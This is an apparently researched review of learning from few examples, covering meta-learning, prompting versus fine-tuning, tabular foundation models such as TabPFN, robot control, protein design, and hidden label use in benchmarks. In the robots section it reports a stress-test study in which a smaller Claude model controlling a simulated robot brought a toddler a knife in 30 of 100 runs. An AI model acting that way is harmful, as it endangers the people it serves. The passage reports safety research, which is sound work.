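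In a second test, Reuss, Macdonald and colleagues (2025) trained models to identify the crop in a field from a year of satellite readings (*Meta-learning For Few-Shot Time Series Crop Type Classification*). They pretrained the models on fields in Latvia, then gave them a few labelled fields from neighbouring Estonia, which has 127 crop classes, 46 of which were not in the Latvian data.

Accuracy is misleading here because 48% of Estonian fields are meadow. A model that always predicts "meadow" would be more accurate than most of the models trained on ten or fewer examples per class. Reuss and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

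| Kappa with this many examples per class | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Plain pretraining, then fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| MAML, then fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

MAML scored higher than plain pretraining at all four points, but by 500 examples it did no better than a model that had never trained on Latvian fields. Results often varied by 0.03 to 0.06 between runs. For comparison, a model trained from scratch on all 105,543 Estonian training fields reached 0.71. Adding data from Portugal to the pretraining lowered most scores, including MAML's at 100 examples, which fell from 0.41 to 0.39. Portugal has a different climate, different growing seasons and many different crops.

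The variety of the data may explain why plain pretraining lost here but won on photographs. Reuss and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Miranda and colleagues, in which plain pretraining did better on uniform datasets and MAML on diverse ones, though the differences were generally small. That fits the overall evidence fairly well. Meta-learning has an edge in some conditions, such as noisy labels, but plain pretraining is the better default for images.

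### Language: the first few examples in a prompt

In early results for prompting, accuracy rose quickly with the first example and then more slowly. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with a prompt full of examples. The first example added 3.7 points, and all the others together added 3.2. A worked trivia question doesn't contain the answer to a different one, so the examples presumably helped GPT-3 use facts it already had, for instance by showing how short the answer should be.

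Later models accept far longer prompts than GPT-3 did, and in 2024 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues tested prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples, which they called many-shot in-context learning. One of their tasks takes a string of 20 binary digits and asks for the parity, "Even" or "Odd", at each position. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues repeated the task in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025). With 100 examples, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 20% of the strings entirely right. Guessing would succeed about once in a million tries, so the model did learn something from the prompt. But Gemma 2, a smaller open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, struggled to reach 2% even with 300 examples. After fine-tuning on about 100 examples, Gemma 2 got every string right.

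The lookup that Gao and Gao traced inside smaller models would explain the difference, because it works only with categories the model already represents, while fine-tuning can teach the model a missing one.

### Prompting, fine-tuning, or both

Bornschein and colleagues also ran the broadest of these comparisons, on 23 tasks from Big Bench Hard, a set of tasks that were difficult for language models in 2022. They compared prompting, fine-tuning, and a combination of the two, in which they fine-tune the model on prompts that contain examples from the same task and also put examples in the prompt at test time. The table gives average accuracy with 30 examples and with all available examples, usually 150.

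| Gemma 2 size | Prompting, 30 → 150 | Fine-tuning, 30 → 150 | Both, 30 → 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 37.2% → 37.6% | 27.3% → 50.7% | 55.3% → 67.5% |
| 9 billion | 57.1% → 56.6% | 52.8% → 69.7% | 68.7% → 78.7% |
| 27 billion | 64.6% → 64.2% | 62.6% → 72.6% | 72.3% → 81.8% |

Prompting did no better with 150 examples than with 30, although Bornschein and colleagues reported its best result from prompts of 1 to 100 examples. Fine-tuning was behind prompting at 30 examples and well ahead at 150. Combining the two methods beat either one alone at every size, though with only about three examples it was about as good as prompting. The combination needed between a third and a tenth as many examples as the other methods to reach the same accuracy. With 30 examples, the 9-billion-parameter model that used both methods beat the 27-billion-parameter model that used prompting alone.

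Fine-tuning requires choosing a learning rate and a number of passes through the data, and researchers often make those choices with a large extra set of labelled examples that they leave out of their reported counts. Bornschein and colleagues used each example first as a test item and then as training data, so the 30 examples covered the choice of settings as well.

The prompts contained no instructions, however, so the results probably understate what prompting can do. The plateau also depends on the model. With prompting alone, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 72.8% to 76.6% on the same tasks. Fine-tuning can also make results worse. In translation from Kurdish and Bemba into English, both fine-tuned versions of Gemma did slightly worse than the prompted one. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the model was already using translation skills from pretraining, which a few gradient steps could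 only weaken.

### When a thousand examples in the prompt do help

Prompting can keep improving with many more examples if a model has practised learning from long prompts. In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) continued training an ordinary chat model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, on about three million synthetic tasks. Each task is a table generated by a random program, with up to 1,024 labelled rows followed by rows to label. This is meta-learning in the old sense, with a language model as the learner.

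They then tested it on real tables from fields such as finance and medicine, and compared it with general language models and with two methods built for tables, a random forest and TabICL. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees and trains from scratch on each table. TabICL is a neural network pretrained to label a table's rows from labeled examples in its input.

| Labelled rows | o3-mini | GPT-5 mini | Qwen 2.5 | MachineLearningLM | Random forest | TabICL |
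|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57.0% | 57.8% | 51.8% | 58.4% | 59.1% | 57.4% |
| 32 | 59.0% | 60.2% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| 128 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 72.0% | 74.3% | 76.0% |
| 512 | 58.8% | 62.5% | 60.1% | 75.3% | 77.7% | 80.9% |

With eight example rows, nearly all the methods scored within a few points of each other. With 512, MachineLearningLM had gained 17 points, GPT-5 mini five and o3-mini two. MachineLearningLM kept improving up to 1,024 rows, while o3-mini did slightly better with 64 rows than with 512. A random forest could extract enough information from the rows in the long prompts, so the general models improved little because they failed to use the examples. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

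Dong and colleagues removed the column names from the tables, which keeps the test fair to the random forest but takes away a language model's main advantage. On a dataset about customers who cancel a service, TabuLa, a language model trained for tables, used the column names and reached 91.4% with 32 rows, while the random forest needed 512 rows to reach 91.1%. This illustrates how a good description can replace hundreds of examples, although TabuLa did worse than the random forest on other tables, and its training data may have included some of these public datasets.

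### The best choice at each size, and its price

Across these experiments the best method changes with the total number of labelled examples:

| Labelled examples in all | Images | Text | Tables without column names |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 to 5 | Fine-tuning a pretrained network, barely ahead of a simple classifier | Prompting, with or without fine-tuning | No result |
| About 10 | Fine-tuning, with a clear lead on unfamiliar kinds of image | Prompting and fine-tuning together | Random forest or TabICL, narrowly |
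| About 100 | Fine-tuning | Prompting and fine-tuning together | TabICL |
| About 1,000 | Fine-tuning, if the trend continues | No broad comparison | TabICL, judging by 512 rows |

The most accurate method rarely needs the least computation. Fitting a simple classifier to frozen image features takes very little, while Luo and colleagues say full fine-tuning takes an extremely large amount because the whole network must be trained again for every new task. MAML needs more computation than plain pretraining, even before it is adapted to a new task. On the crop data, it needed longer training and more tuning of its settings for a small gain.

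Prompting a language model needs no training, but the model must process the examples again for each new question unless the developer stores the intermediate results. Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* that computation grows with the square of the number of tokens for in-context learning, but only in proportion to it for fine-tuning. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 multiplies the computation for fine-tuning by about 100 and the number of attention comparisons in prompting by about 10,000.

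Putting several questions in one prompt means the model reads fewer rows per question. With 1,024 examples and one question, it reads 1,025 rows to make one prediction. With 50 questions, it reads 1,074 rows to make 50 predictions, or about 21 rows each. A fine-tuned model reads only the row in question, so fine-tuning probably takes less computation for a task with many thousands of questions, and prompting probably takes less for a task with a few. MachineLearningLM avoids retraining for each new table, but Dong and colleagues first trained it for 300 hours on 40 graphics processors, or 12,000 processor-hours, to read tables this way.

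## What do these methods achieve in practical use?

Learning from few examples has had its clearest practical success on tables of data, such as a spreadsheet with one row per patient and a column to predict. Most such tables are small. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that 76% of the datasets on OpenML, a website where researchers share datasets, have fewer than 10,000 rows.

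Pretraining was long difficult to apply to tables because the same number can mean different things in different tables. A 7 might be a pH in one and a count of children in the next, whereas the word "dog" means much the same on every web page. For about twenty years the standard method has therefore been gradient-boosted decision trees, in programs such as XGBoost and CatBoost. These programs build many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and they train from scratch on every new table. Getting their best accuracy also requires trying many settings, which can take hours.

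### TabPFN

TabPFN, by Hollmann and colleagues, is a transformer that takes a whole table as input, with labels on only some rows, and predicts the missing labels in a single pass. This is in-context learning with table rows instead of sentences, and it is also meta-learning in the older sense.

All of the tasks it trained on were synthetic. A program generated each table in four steps:

1. It drew the table's size, number of columns and difficulty at random.
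2. It drew a random graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, known as a structural causal model.
3. For each row, it fed random noise into the graph's starting points and passed the numbers along the arrows. Each arrow applied some transformation, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and added more noise.
4. It picked some points in the graph as columns and one as the label, then spoiled the result in realistic ways, for example by deleting values.

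The generator produced about 100 million synthetic tables. For each one, the training procedure hid some of the labels and adjusted the network to predict them. Training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. The process used no real tables, so benchmark tables can't have leaked into the training data, but developers can still adjust the generator until results improve on familiar kinds of table.

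Hollmann and colleagues describe the result as approximate Bayesian prediction, with the generator as the prior:

p(label | row, table) = Σ p(label | row, rule) × p(rule | table)

The sum runs over every rule the generator could have used. Suppose it makes only two kinds of table, each with two yes-or-no columns, A and B. The label copies A in half of the tables and B in the other half, and in both kinds 10% of the labels are wrong. A new table has three labelled rows, and A and B disagree in all of them. The label matches A twice and B once. This has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if the label copies A and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if it copies B, so the odds are nine to one that the label copies A. For a fourth row, where A is "yes" and B is "no", the probability of "yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

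Among all the generated tables with that pattern, 82% have "yes" as the hidden label, so a network that predicts hidden labels as well as possible outputs 0.82. It does this without anyone programming the calculation into it. Nobody could carry out the sum for TabPFN's real generator, but the network learns to approximate it.

The prior also limits what the network can learn from a table, as in Xie and colleagues' theory of prompts. If the label in a real table is "yes" whenever A and B are equal, the toy network will be right only about half the time, however many labelled rows it gets, because its generator never makes such a table.

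TabPFN represents each cell of a table as a list of numbers, which it updates using attention, first across the cell's row and then down its column. The order of the rows and columns therefore doesn't affect its predictions, unlike the order of examples in a language model's prompt. The network can also store its results for the labelled rows and reuse them. For a table of 10,000 rows and ten columns, this cut the time for a new prediction on an ordinary processor from 32 seconds to 0.1.

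Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. CatBoost was the strongest of the standard methods at default settings.

| Normalised score | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a class, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Predicting a class, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Predicting a number, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Predicting a number, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

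In classification, TabPFN needed 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest standard methods that had been tuned for four hours. The lead may be smaller than it looks, because the scores are normalised so that the worst method on each dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the methods' ROC-AUC on a dataset ranges from 0.80 to 0.84, a normalised gap of 0.13 is about half a percentage point. CatBoost won on some datasets, but TabPFN won on most and took almost no effort to use.

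### Bigger tables, and the critics

Prior Labs, which now develops TabPFN, raised the limit to 50,000 rows in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025). In one pass, this version beat tuned tree models on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, and matched AutoGluon 1.4, which tunes and combines many models over four hours. The headline figure, a 100% win rate on smaller classification tables, is less impressive because the comparison was with XGBoost at its default settings.

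The developers also used the previous TabPFN to help design this one. They trained about 100 networks, each with a different combination of some 50 settings, and recorded how well each performed. Most methods would overfit on the resulting table of 100 rows and 50 columns. The previous TabPFN used it to predict the scores of 10,000 untried combinations, and the developers used their computing resources on the promising ones. The method is useful for problems like this, where each row of data requires an entire training run.

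*TabPFN-3.5*, the company's September 2026 report, describes a version that accepts a million rows. Its most accurate variant ranked first of 89 entries on TabArena. It beat the best method that isn't a pretrained table model on 96% of the data splits, and its closest pretrained rival, a version of Google's TabFM, on 57%. Companies can test the downloadable model on their own data, but the licence bars them from using it in production.

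These are a vendor's figures, and two of TabArena's maintainers work at Prior Labs. But the same two also helped write the most useful criticism, *Beyond IID* (2026), in which Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks mostly contain the kind of task at which pretrained table models already do well. IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", meaning that the test rows are a random sample from the same pool as the training rows. Real uses often differ. A hospital may want predictions from a model whose training rows all came from other hospitals, or a bank may have to judge next month's transactions by last month's.

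Purucker and colleagues selected 142 of 1,128 datasets, including many that split training and test rows by time or group. Pretrained table models, used without any tuning, were clearly the best on half of the datasets, level with the best conventional method on another 20%, and worse on the remaining 42. When the researchers separated the possible causes, two were statistically significant: more than 100,000 training rows, and test rows from a group absent from the training rows, such as a new hospital. The models also did worse at predicting the future, but this mostly reflected dataset size, since 57% of the datasets with a time split had more than 100,000 rows.

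For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs changed the synthetic data generator, among other things, so that it also produces tables whose test rows come from a new group. The new version leads the *Beyond IID* benchmark overall and matches the best conventional methods on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows. Tuned neural networks still lead on the full sets of grouped, time-split and large tables.

The benchmark also excludes datasets with fewer than 100 training rows, which is the range of most few-shot tests. Dong and colleagues' results for TabICL, a model of the same kind as TabPFN, suggest that the advantage is small in that range, so "few examples" for these models means hundreds or thousands of rows.

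Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) raise a different criticism in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, about the amount of computation these models use. In each of eight models, they replaced a run of consecutive layers with one linear map fitted without labels. Replacing half of the layers reduced the median ROC-AUC across 171 datasets by at most 0.002. TabFM with half its layers replaced still beat tuned trees and all the other models at full depth. Deleting the same layers without replacing them made most of the models collapse, so the layers do contribute, but their function evidently doesn't require much depth.

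On intensive care records, a TabPFN-3 cut down to a single layer scored 0.009 lower than the full model, but it answered stored queries 2.4 times as fast with a sixth of the memory, which matters to a clinic that has to run the model on its own machines. The losses from such heavy cutting grew with the size of the table. Averaged over six of the models, the loss was largest on a puzzle dataset whose label follows a logical rule over several columns. Cannistraci and Vogt's results suggest that pretrained table models owe their accuracy on typical tables more to what the training tables contained than to long chains of computation.

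### Clinical prediction

Medicine is an obvious use for these methods, since there are few patients with a given disease and labeling their data takes a doctor's time. Prior Labs counted 100 published uses of TabPFN by November 2025, and more than half were in health care. The health care uses include diagnosis, prognosis and predicting how a patient will respond to treatment.

Published uses are a poor guide to the average benefit, because researchers who try a new method and see no gain have less reason to write about it. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues did publish a null result, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*. A hospital that already runs a well-tuned tree model may gain no accuracy by switching to a foundation model. Foundation models need less tuning, which matters more to a research group that builds a new model every month than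 to a clinic that keeps one for years.

Moving a model from one hospital to another also involves the kind of grouped data on which Purucker and colleagues found that pretrained models lagged. Language models do not look like an easy alternative on the evidence so far, since they estimated dementia risk poorly even when given worked examples.

Rehabilitation is a harder case because each patient is practically a new task. In the doctoral thesis *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity*, Xu (2025) worked on a powered hand brace for people who have had a stroke. The brace has to infer the patient's intended movement from body signals so that it can help at the right moment. Stroke survivors can't sit through long recording sessions, so Xu used meta-learning to prepare a classifier that adapts quickly to a new patient, or to a new session with the same patient. Another of the thesis's four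 approaches trained the patient and the classifier together so that each adapted to the other, which few-shot benchmarks never allow.

### Robots

Teaching a robot arm a new skill still usually takes many examples. Someone does the task "hundreds of times" by remote control, one interviewee told Scientific American, and developers then train a model on the recordings. The interviewee had visited the robotics company Physical Intelligence and was surprised by how much this method can do. With more demonstrations, the company's robots could insert a key or spread peanut butter using only cameras, though these tasks had seemed to require a sense of touch.

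Language models offer a way to skip the demonstrations. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, a test in which each model controls a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice episodes in different rooms, during which it may write notes and code. It is then tested in ten new scenes, keeping only the files it wrote.

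As in the RL² experiments, the system has to collect its own examples, but it stores what it learns in text files rather than in a network's internal state.

GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI, did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor, and these three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes. Between them, the models placed only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The laundry task involves soft objects that change shape, while the piano and abacus tasks mostly require the right answer and precise finger movements.

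How well a language model can operate a robot also depends on whether it controls the motors directly or through another controller. Researchers at Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they have to drive the joints directly, and do much better when they supervise a controller already trained for movement. A good part of the skill then comes from the controller's training data.

Comparisons with ordinary robot software point in both directions:

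- Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, a blog post for the data company Toloka, tested a real two-armed robot on picking out the right object. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time and conventional control software 30%. Each episode cost about $5.
- RoboColiseum, a simulated test, compared four leading language models with models built for robots. According to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, the language models were better at following instructions and judging space. All four lost to a specialised model at pouring, opening doors and stocking shelves.
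- Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot models, has language models in the first two places of its index. Even so, on the five benchmarks the company has followed longest, the best system could reliably do only 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months before.

The newest models tend to perform best, so a specialised model's lead from October may not last long. One detail from RoboColiseum is likely to stay relevant, though. A model recognised a cooking pot but kept gripping it awkwardly, and adding one instruction to hold it by the handles fixed the problem. As with the zero-shot prompts discussed earlier, the model could do the task but lacked information a person would take for granted.

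*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested Claude models in everyday situations, first in written scenarios and then with a simulated robot to control. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios. With the robot they often misread their surroundings, and one of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use. The results do show that good zero-shot behaviour in text is weak evidence that the same model will behave well when controlling a robot.

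### Biology

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a laboratory can spend weeks measuring the effect of changing a single one. In 2021, Joshua Meier and colleagues at Facebook showed that a model can predict these effects without any such measurements. They trained a network to fill in missing amino acids in tens of millions of natural proteins. To score a mutation, they compared the probabilities the network gives to the new and original amino acids. If those are 0.02 and 0.40, the score is ln(0.02/0.40), or about −3, and a strongly negative score suggests damage. The method works because natural selection has removed most harmful versions. For the same reason, it can mislead when a biologist wants a property that natural selection did not favor.

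General language models can now make similar predictions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 at ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, compared with 0.41 for the older GPT-5.6, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's study. If the score is a rank correlation, as is usual for this task, a perfect ordering would score 1. In that case the model can help researchers choose which mutations to measure first, but it can't replace the measurements.

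Designing a new protein that binds to a chosen target is harder, but success is easier to verify. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported designs that bound to all five targets in laboratory tests. GPT-6.2 worked out the shapes by reasoning and writing code. The partner laboratory made and tested 322 designs, of which 35 (10.9%) bound. One target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one.

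凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this 10.9% binding rate with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is rough because the targets differed. For a 95% chance of finding at least one design that binds, a laboratory would have to test about 26 designs at the 10.9% rate and about 15 at 19%. Both numbers are small compared with the millions of candidates tested in traditional drug screening.

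GPT-6.2 also relied on specialised models to supply the amino acid sequences for its shapes and to select which designs went to the laboratory. Three of the targets, PD-L1, VEGF-A and IL-17A, already have approved drugs, so the pretraining text must contain a good deal about what binds to them. OpenAI acknowledges that memorisation may have affected some of the computer benchmarks in its study.

Anthropic ran larger experiments with Claude and reported the outcome of every design, including failed campaigns, which is rare. Of 1,320 protein designs against 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports the best and worst results. On one target, 40% of the designs by the company's Mythos preview model worked, compared with 3.7% for human entrants in an earlier competition. None of 90 designs worked on maltose-binding protein, which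 has an unusually smooth surface. On a third target, the Mythos preview failed but the less capable Opus 4.8 succeeded, and Anthropic could not explain why.

Binding to a target is also only the first step towards a drug. The molecule must bind to little else, stay intact in the body and do no harm, and neither company's hit rate measures these properties.

### Forecasting

A company that wants to predict next week's sales of a new product may have only a few weeks of history. The usual approach is to fit a small statistical model, such as exponential smoothing, to each series separately. Shi Bin Hoo and colleagues found in 2024 that TabPFN can also make these forecasts if the series is first converted into a table. Each past day becomes a row, with columns such as the day number, weekday and month, and that day's sales as the label. Future days are rows without labels, which TabPFN predicts.

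Prior Labs reports that this beat models built for time series, and that the general TabPFN-3.5, which was not trained on time series, beats the company's forecasting version on the fev-bench benchmark. The evidence is weaker than for ordinary tables because both claims come from the developers.

Given only sixty days of a bakery's sales from April and May, the method has no information about the Christmas season, because its prior is made of random causal graphs. Amazon's Chronos and similar forecasters pretrain on large collections of real series, so they may have learned that December is unusual for shops. In that case, the forecast relies on other businesses' sales records as much as on the bakery's own.

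### What the successes have in common

In all these fields, the methods work best where the earlier training resembles the new task. Tables allow the most direct test of this, because researchers can change only the prior. Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025) did so in *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*. They searched for settings of the synthetic-table generator, such as the share of categorical columns, at which TabPFN fell furthest behind the best of several standard methods. They used this gap instead of TabPFN's raw error because some tables are hard for every method. They then trained TabPFN further on 90,000 more synthetic tables, weighted towards those settings.

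After further training equal to about 1% of what it had already done, the network's average normalised score rose from 0.903 to 0.930 on TabArena and from 0.748 to 0.817 on a second benchmark. The network's size and the number of examples it got from the real tables stayed the same, and only its prior changed.

The successes also come where answers are easy to check. A protein design that doesn't bind its target uses up one laboratory test, so a method that fails nine times in ten is still valuable. Software can improve those odds by filtering designs before they are tested. Researchers at Anthropic tested structure-prediction programs as filters on 3,532 older designs with known outcomes, of which only 391 had bound. An analyst with a table can hide some of the labelled rows and see within seconds whether TabPFN beats her tree model. It is harder to check whether a patient's prognosis was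 right, or whether a household robot will stay away from knives.

A test of a method has to match the method's intended use. An investigator who looks for fraud among past transactions can test a method on a random sample of them, but a bank that wants to block fraud as it happens must test on transactions later than any in the training data. Purucker and colleagues scored the same methods on two datasets with natural groups, once on random rows and once on groups kept out of training. The two tests ranked the methods in substantially different orders.

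## Do reported results count all the data that was used?

A five-shot result may depend on far more than five labelled examples. The researcher usually has the whole benchmark, and may have used hundreds of other labelled items to choose the prompt, the learning rate or when to stop training. Someone who has only five labelled examples in practice can't do this. The model may also have trained on the test classes, or even on the test items, before the new task began.

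### Prompts and settings chosen with extra labels

Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings for GPT-3's prompts and chose between them using validation data (labelled examples outside the prompt). Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this "tuned" few-shot learning. In "true" few-shot learning, researchers can use only the few examples to make such choices.

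They measured the difference on factual questions, such as where a person was born. They tested nine models up to the size of GPT-3, with about 12 candidate wordings for each of 41 kinds of fact. With five examples, one way to choose a wording is cross-validation, which means leaving out one example, putting the other four in the prompt, checking the model's answer to the one left out, and repeating this for all five. The chosen wordings were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the wording that did best on held-out questions. In about a quarter of cases, the chosen wording was roughly 13 points worse than an average one. Using 40 examples instead of five did not clearly help.

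The gap may be slightly overstated. The researchers appear to have picked the best wording by its score on the test questions. With 120 questions per kind of fact, a score has a standard error of about four points, so part of the best wording's lead is luck. However, results that other researchers tune on test data benefit from luck in the same way.

Choosing settings for fine-tuning raises the same problem. ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on a set of eight language tasks called SuperGLUE, fine-tunes a model on 32 examples. Perez and colleagues tried 16 combinations of two settings. Choosing the best combination with validation data gave an average score of 77.2%. Choosing by cross-validation on the 32 examples gave 73.0%, slightly worse than choosing at random (73.9%). The older method iPET had a published score of 76.8%, so ADAPET's lead depended on labels outside the 32. iPET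 might also have scored lower if its settings had been chosen using only the 32 examples, but the researchers did not test this.

Even a zero-shot score can depend on labels. Perez and colleagues noticed in OpenAI's published code that the CLIP team had tuned its prompts and class names on ImageNet's training set, which has 1.28 million labelled images. The prompts added about five points to the score. The classifier was not trained on the ImageNet labels, but a user without labels could not have found the prompts the same way.

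### Image methods tuned on the test set

Many methods combine CLIP's zero-shot classifier with a few labelled images per class. Tip-Adapter, for example, raises a class's score when the new photograph resembles that class's labelled images, and two settings control the size of the increase. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original Tip-Adapter work tuned both settings on the test set.

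Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, reran such methods with one fixed configuration for all 11 datasets and compared them with a linear classifier on CLIP's features, initialized with the embeddings of the class names.

| Labelled images per class | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
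| Tip-Adapter | 58.9% | 61.5% | 64.6% |
| CLIP-Adapter | 58.4% | 66.2% | 73.4% |
| Linear classifier, starting from class names | 61.3% | 68.0% | 74.4% |

The linear classifier beat both adapters at every size. The researchers had a reason to favour it, because they were promoting a refinement of it, but Li and colleagues later found a similar result in a comparison that favoured the competing approach. They built classifiers that blend the class-name embedding with the average labelled image, and used the test set itself to set the blend. Two linear classifiers that used only the few labelled images still did better, by 1.9 and 1.5 points on average.

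A common compromise is to tune on up to four extra images per class, so a "1-shot" method uses two images per class and a "16-shot" method uses 20. When Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues gave the linear classifier the same total number of images, it beat Tip-Adapter at 1-shot (64.9% against 63.3%) and tied with it at 16-shot.

The usual ImageNet protocol has no separate test set. *LE-GDA* (2026) points out that the published code for a rival method, GDA-CLIP, chooses its blending weight on the same 50,000 images used for the final score. Tuning one number on 50,000 images can hardly cause overfitting, so the score is probably about right. But a 16-shot ImageNet classifier is supposed to need only 16,000 labelled images, and this one used 66,000, counting the 50,000 used for tuning.

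Whether a user can choose settings without extra labels depends on how many examples there are in total. Cross-validation worked well for Li and colleagues, and the blend it chose scored within 0.9 points of the one tuned on the test set. They had only one number to choose, and four images for each of 101 kinds of food gave them 404 labelled images. With one image per class, none can be held out, and the choice of settings matters most. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rates on a single 1-shot task with satellite images, and accuracy ranged from around 20% to over 60%.

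The researchers' remedy is to train nine classifiers with different settings and average their outputs. On the satellite images, the individual classifiers scored between 42.5% and 71.0%, and the averaged outputs scored 70.2%. This needs no extra labels from the new task, although the researchers centred the settings on values that had worked on another labelled dataset.

### Test classes in the pretraining data

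Labels can also enter during pretraining. Xian and colleagues corrected zero-shot tests in which the image network had already trained on some of the "unseen" classes. They found that every method was more accurate on these classes than on the rest.

Pretraining data can overlap with test categories even when the names differ. *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Video Classification* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that a test of "new" actions included riding an elephant and playing drums, while ImageNet has classes for Indian elephants and drums. All the methods were significantly less accurate without ImageNet pretraining. Overlap may not explain the whole drop, because the benchmark had only 6,400 training videos, too few to train a good network from scratch. The survey *Few-Shot Object Detection* (2021) describes the same problem in systems that locate objects in pictures. Researchers can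 remove the test categories from pretraining, but then they must pretrain again for every new set of categories.

Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain CLIP without the test classes, because its training data isn't public. Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, instead made CLIP forget those classes by shrinking the parameters that mattered much more for them than for other data. They then gave 13 few-shot methods between 1 and 16 labelled images of each forgotten class. Accuracy fell by about 55 points on average. CoOp, which learns the wording of the prompt, fell from 71.4% to 15.3%.

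This probably overstates how much the methods depend on CLIP having trained on the classes. Before it got any examples, the altered model's accuracy was 0.035%, while guessing among 100 to 200 classes would give 0.5 to 1%. A model that had never trained on a class should do about as well as guessing, so the procedure seems to have pushed CLIP towards wrong answers.

Kravets and colleagues checked their procedure on smaller models trained only on ImageNet. For example, they compared models that had never trained on birds with models that had trained on birds and then forgotten them. The 13 methods scored below 14% in both cases, which supports the general finding. But the researchers' own method scored 34.7% on forgotten birds and 17.5% on birds that the model had never trained on, so forgetting had not removed everything the model had learned about birds.

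### The September 2026 audit

Even when no classes overlap, the earlier data may resemble the new task more closely than it would in practice. All of miniImageNet's classes come from one collection of photographs, and all of Omniglot's characters were drawn for one dataset. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (September 2026), measured how much this resemblance helps.

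They used eight datasets: two of everyday photographs, one of medical images, and five of handwriting, historical symbols or music notation. They trained matching, prototypical and relation networks under four conditions:

- no pretraining, so the network learns only from the support set
- pretraining on other classes from the same dataset, which is the standard protocol
- pretraining on a different, labelled dataset
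- pretraining on a different dataset without its labels

The tests were 5-way and 20-way tasks with 1, 5 or 10 shots.

Pretraining on the same dataset raised accuracy by 33.41 points on average, compared with no pretraining. Pretraining on a different labelled dataset raised it by 23.75 points. The researchers call the difference of 9.66 points an optimistic bias in the standard protocol.

The size of that bias depends heavily on the dataset. It was 2.02 points on miniImageNet and 2.98 on CIFAR-FS, the two sets of photographs. The average is much higher because most of the eight datasets contain symbols or handwriting. The systems were also weak by published standards. With standard pretraining they scored 62.3% on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, whereas Snell and colleagues reported 96.0% on the harder 20-way version. Small images and short training may explain the low scores, and better-trained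 networks might show a different bias.

The choice of outside dataset mattered as much as the bias itself. The best source beat the worst by 11.2 points on average. On 20-way 5-shot Omniglot tasks, accuracy ranged from 45.5% to 72.6% depending on the source, so the best outside dataset beat Omniglot's own training classes (61.7%). Adding a poor source can also lower scores in work on crops. When Reuss and colleagues added Portuguese fields to their pretraining data, most scores in Estonia fell.

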